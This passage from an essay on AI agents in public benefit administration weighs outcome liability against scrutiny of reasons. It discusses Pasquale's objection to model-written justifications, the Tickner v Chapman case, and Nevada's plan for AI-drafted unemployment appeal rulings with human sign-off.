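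Liability for outcomes works best where there is a right answer. If the agent miscalculates an income and stops a payment, the office can owe compensation without anyone asking why the error happened. The claimant doesn't have to argue about the model's reasoning, and the office can't avoid liability by having its agent declare better reasons.

Outcome liability works badly for discretionary choices. In the earlier example, a caseworker had the agent review only the 50 people who had complained. All 50 had incomes over the limit, so the rules allowed each suspension and no individual outcome was wrong. The fault was in the reason for choosing them. A reviewer can catch it only by examining that choice or comparing the 50 with everyone else, so outcome liability can't fully replace scrutiny of reasons.

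### Reasons that nobody holds

Pasquale objects in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) that when a model generates a reason, no responsible person has thought it. On this view, an official who lets software write the justification has failed to do part of the job, even if the text is accurate.

Pasquale supports this with *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider what people had submitted, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett wrote that the minister had to "apply his own mind" to the issues. Others could help him find out what the documents contained, but he had to judge their worth himself. American law emphasizes the explanation more than this kind of personal consideration.

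A common answer is to have a person approve the model's draft. Nevada planned to do this for unemployment benefit appeals, using a Google service to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign or revise it. At five minutes each, a referee could sign 96 rulings in an eight-hour day, and Pasquale worries that busy referees would simply approve plausible drafts. A court might then be unable to correct the result, because it cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. Pasquale also discusses auditing officials' thoughtfulness, but cites doubts about whether anyone could define or verify thoughtfulness.

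The objection is less serious if the purpose of a reason is to give someone a fact to contest. A claimant can refute "income of 1,450" with a payslip whether or not any official believed it. Pasquale accepts that some decisions are too simple to need much explanation, such as fining a driver caught on camera running a red light. Comparing an income with a limit is about as simple, although losing the payment matters much more than a fine.

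An official who approves the limit in advance at least holds the general reason for it, but has not considered the particular claimant, and for some decisions somebody should. An official cannot judge in January whether each person who applies in March is in hardship or has a believable explanation. The agent could still assemble the file for these cases, but a person would have to read what the claimant wrote and decide. The 42 people needed to skim 10,000 declarations a day could instead handle about 1,000 such cases a day, spending 20 minutes on each.
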